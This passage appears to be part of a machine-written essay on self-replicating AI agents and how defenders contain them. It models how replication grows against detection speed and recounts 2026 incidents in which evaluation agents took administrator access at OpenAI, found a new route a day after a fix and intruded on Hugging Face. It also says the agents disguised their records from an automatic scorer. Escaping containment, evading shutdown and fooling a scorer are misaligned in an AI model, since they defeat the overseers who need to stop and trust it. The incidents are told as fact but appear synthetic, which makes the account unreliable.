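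Once defenders find one copy, the outcome depends on how quickly that discovery leads them to the others. At a 6% success rate and an hour per attempt, the number of copies grows about fourfold every day if nobody removes any. If defenders took five days to work out what to look for, there would be more than a thousand times as many copies by then. If each attempt instead took a day because of the search for targets, the number would grow by only about a third in those five days. The time it takes to find targets therefore largely determines whether defenders have time to respond.

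The table's numbers may all be too high. Mandiant's median comes mostly from human intruders, and copies of a language model would probably be easier to notice. If the median were two days instead of 14, every number in the table would be one-seventh as large, and a population with a 6% success rate and a day's search would die out.

### The closest thing to a contest

No published experiment seems to have tested replicating agents against defenders who looked for them and changed tactics. Palisade's targets had no defensive layers, and the Shanghai process couldn't learn. The closest case is the Hugging Face incident, in which agents and human responders acted against each other, but the agents weren't copying themselves.

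On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the shared software service. OpenAI's staff received an alert the next day and traced the activity to an evaluation, but decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, after the service had failed, they took it offline and revoked the agents' access. That day and the next, they also blocked the routes they knew the agents had used. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had found another way through.

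The next alert, on 19 July, led to a much broader response. In the first hours of 20 July, staff shut down six environments that agents had created, disabled 311 message stores and removed 22 administrator accounts. They also blocked the whole evaluation from running that day. By 23 July, they believed they had stopped all work using the research model's family, but on 29 July they found one more version, with little traffic, and shut that down too.

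These two rounds fit METR's conclusion from the spring. The agents got around a narrow fix within about a day of restarting, but a high-priority shutdown stopped them. Even so, a company that owned all the machines needed nine days to find the last version of its own model. Defenders would have much more trouble finding a quiet copy on strangers' machines.

No single agent needed weeks of coherent work to find a new route on 8 July. The agents were looking for a software weakness, so they could test an idea and see immediately whether it worked. They didn't have to predict what the responders would do next, and they got a second chance because OpenAI restarted the evaluations.

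Hugging Face's defenders were quicker, taking at most five days. Agents first got into the company's systems on 11 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company had already detected the intrusion, removed the attackers' footholds and rebuilt the affected machines.

AI also helped the defenders. A language model that sorts security alerts helped reveal the intrusion, and other agents then analysed the record of more than 17,000 actions in hours instead of the days people would have needed. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the material, so it switched to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that did best in Zhou and Freeman's experiment. Better models will therefore help defenders respond faster as well as helping copies, and it isn't clear which effect will be larger.

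Fortune (2026) reports that most of the agents' actions failed, but together they found a way in. One detection in about 17,600 actions would put the risk per action near 0.006%, far below the 1% used as an illustration earlier. A slower attacker might face a higher risk, because these agents did most of their work over a weekend and probably finished much of it before anyone could have responded.

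The incident can't show how agents react when someone removes them from an outside company's systems. A large share of the agents had already stopped on 12 July for reasons unrelated to Hugging Face's response, and the attack ended the next day. The agents also weren't trying to outlast anyone. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), one of the investigators writes that they made little effort to be sneaky or plan for the long term. They worked to disguise their records from an automatic scorer, and she thinks they could easily have directed the same effort at human investigators.

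METR tentatively planned to repeat its assessment in late 2026, but doesn't appear to have published a second report by 5 December. If task horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they grew about fivefold between the end of the first assessment and that date. Nobody has published a comparable measurement of how agents' stealth or judgement changed over the same months.

The closest thing to an update is a personal forecast by Cotra, who led the spring assessment with Hjalmar Wijk. In late August she wrote that frontier agents would probably be able to set up a covert, persistent rogue deployment within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. She based this on the incident and the rapid progress she expects, since nobody has tested such a deployment against a determined search. The forecast is also about agents inside an AI company, which would use computing power the company had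 already paid for. Copies outside would have to stay hidden and also pay for their machines or keep taking new ones, so they might not manage it by then.
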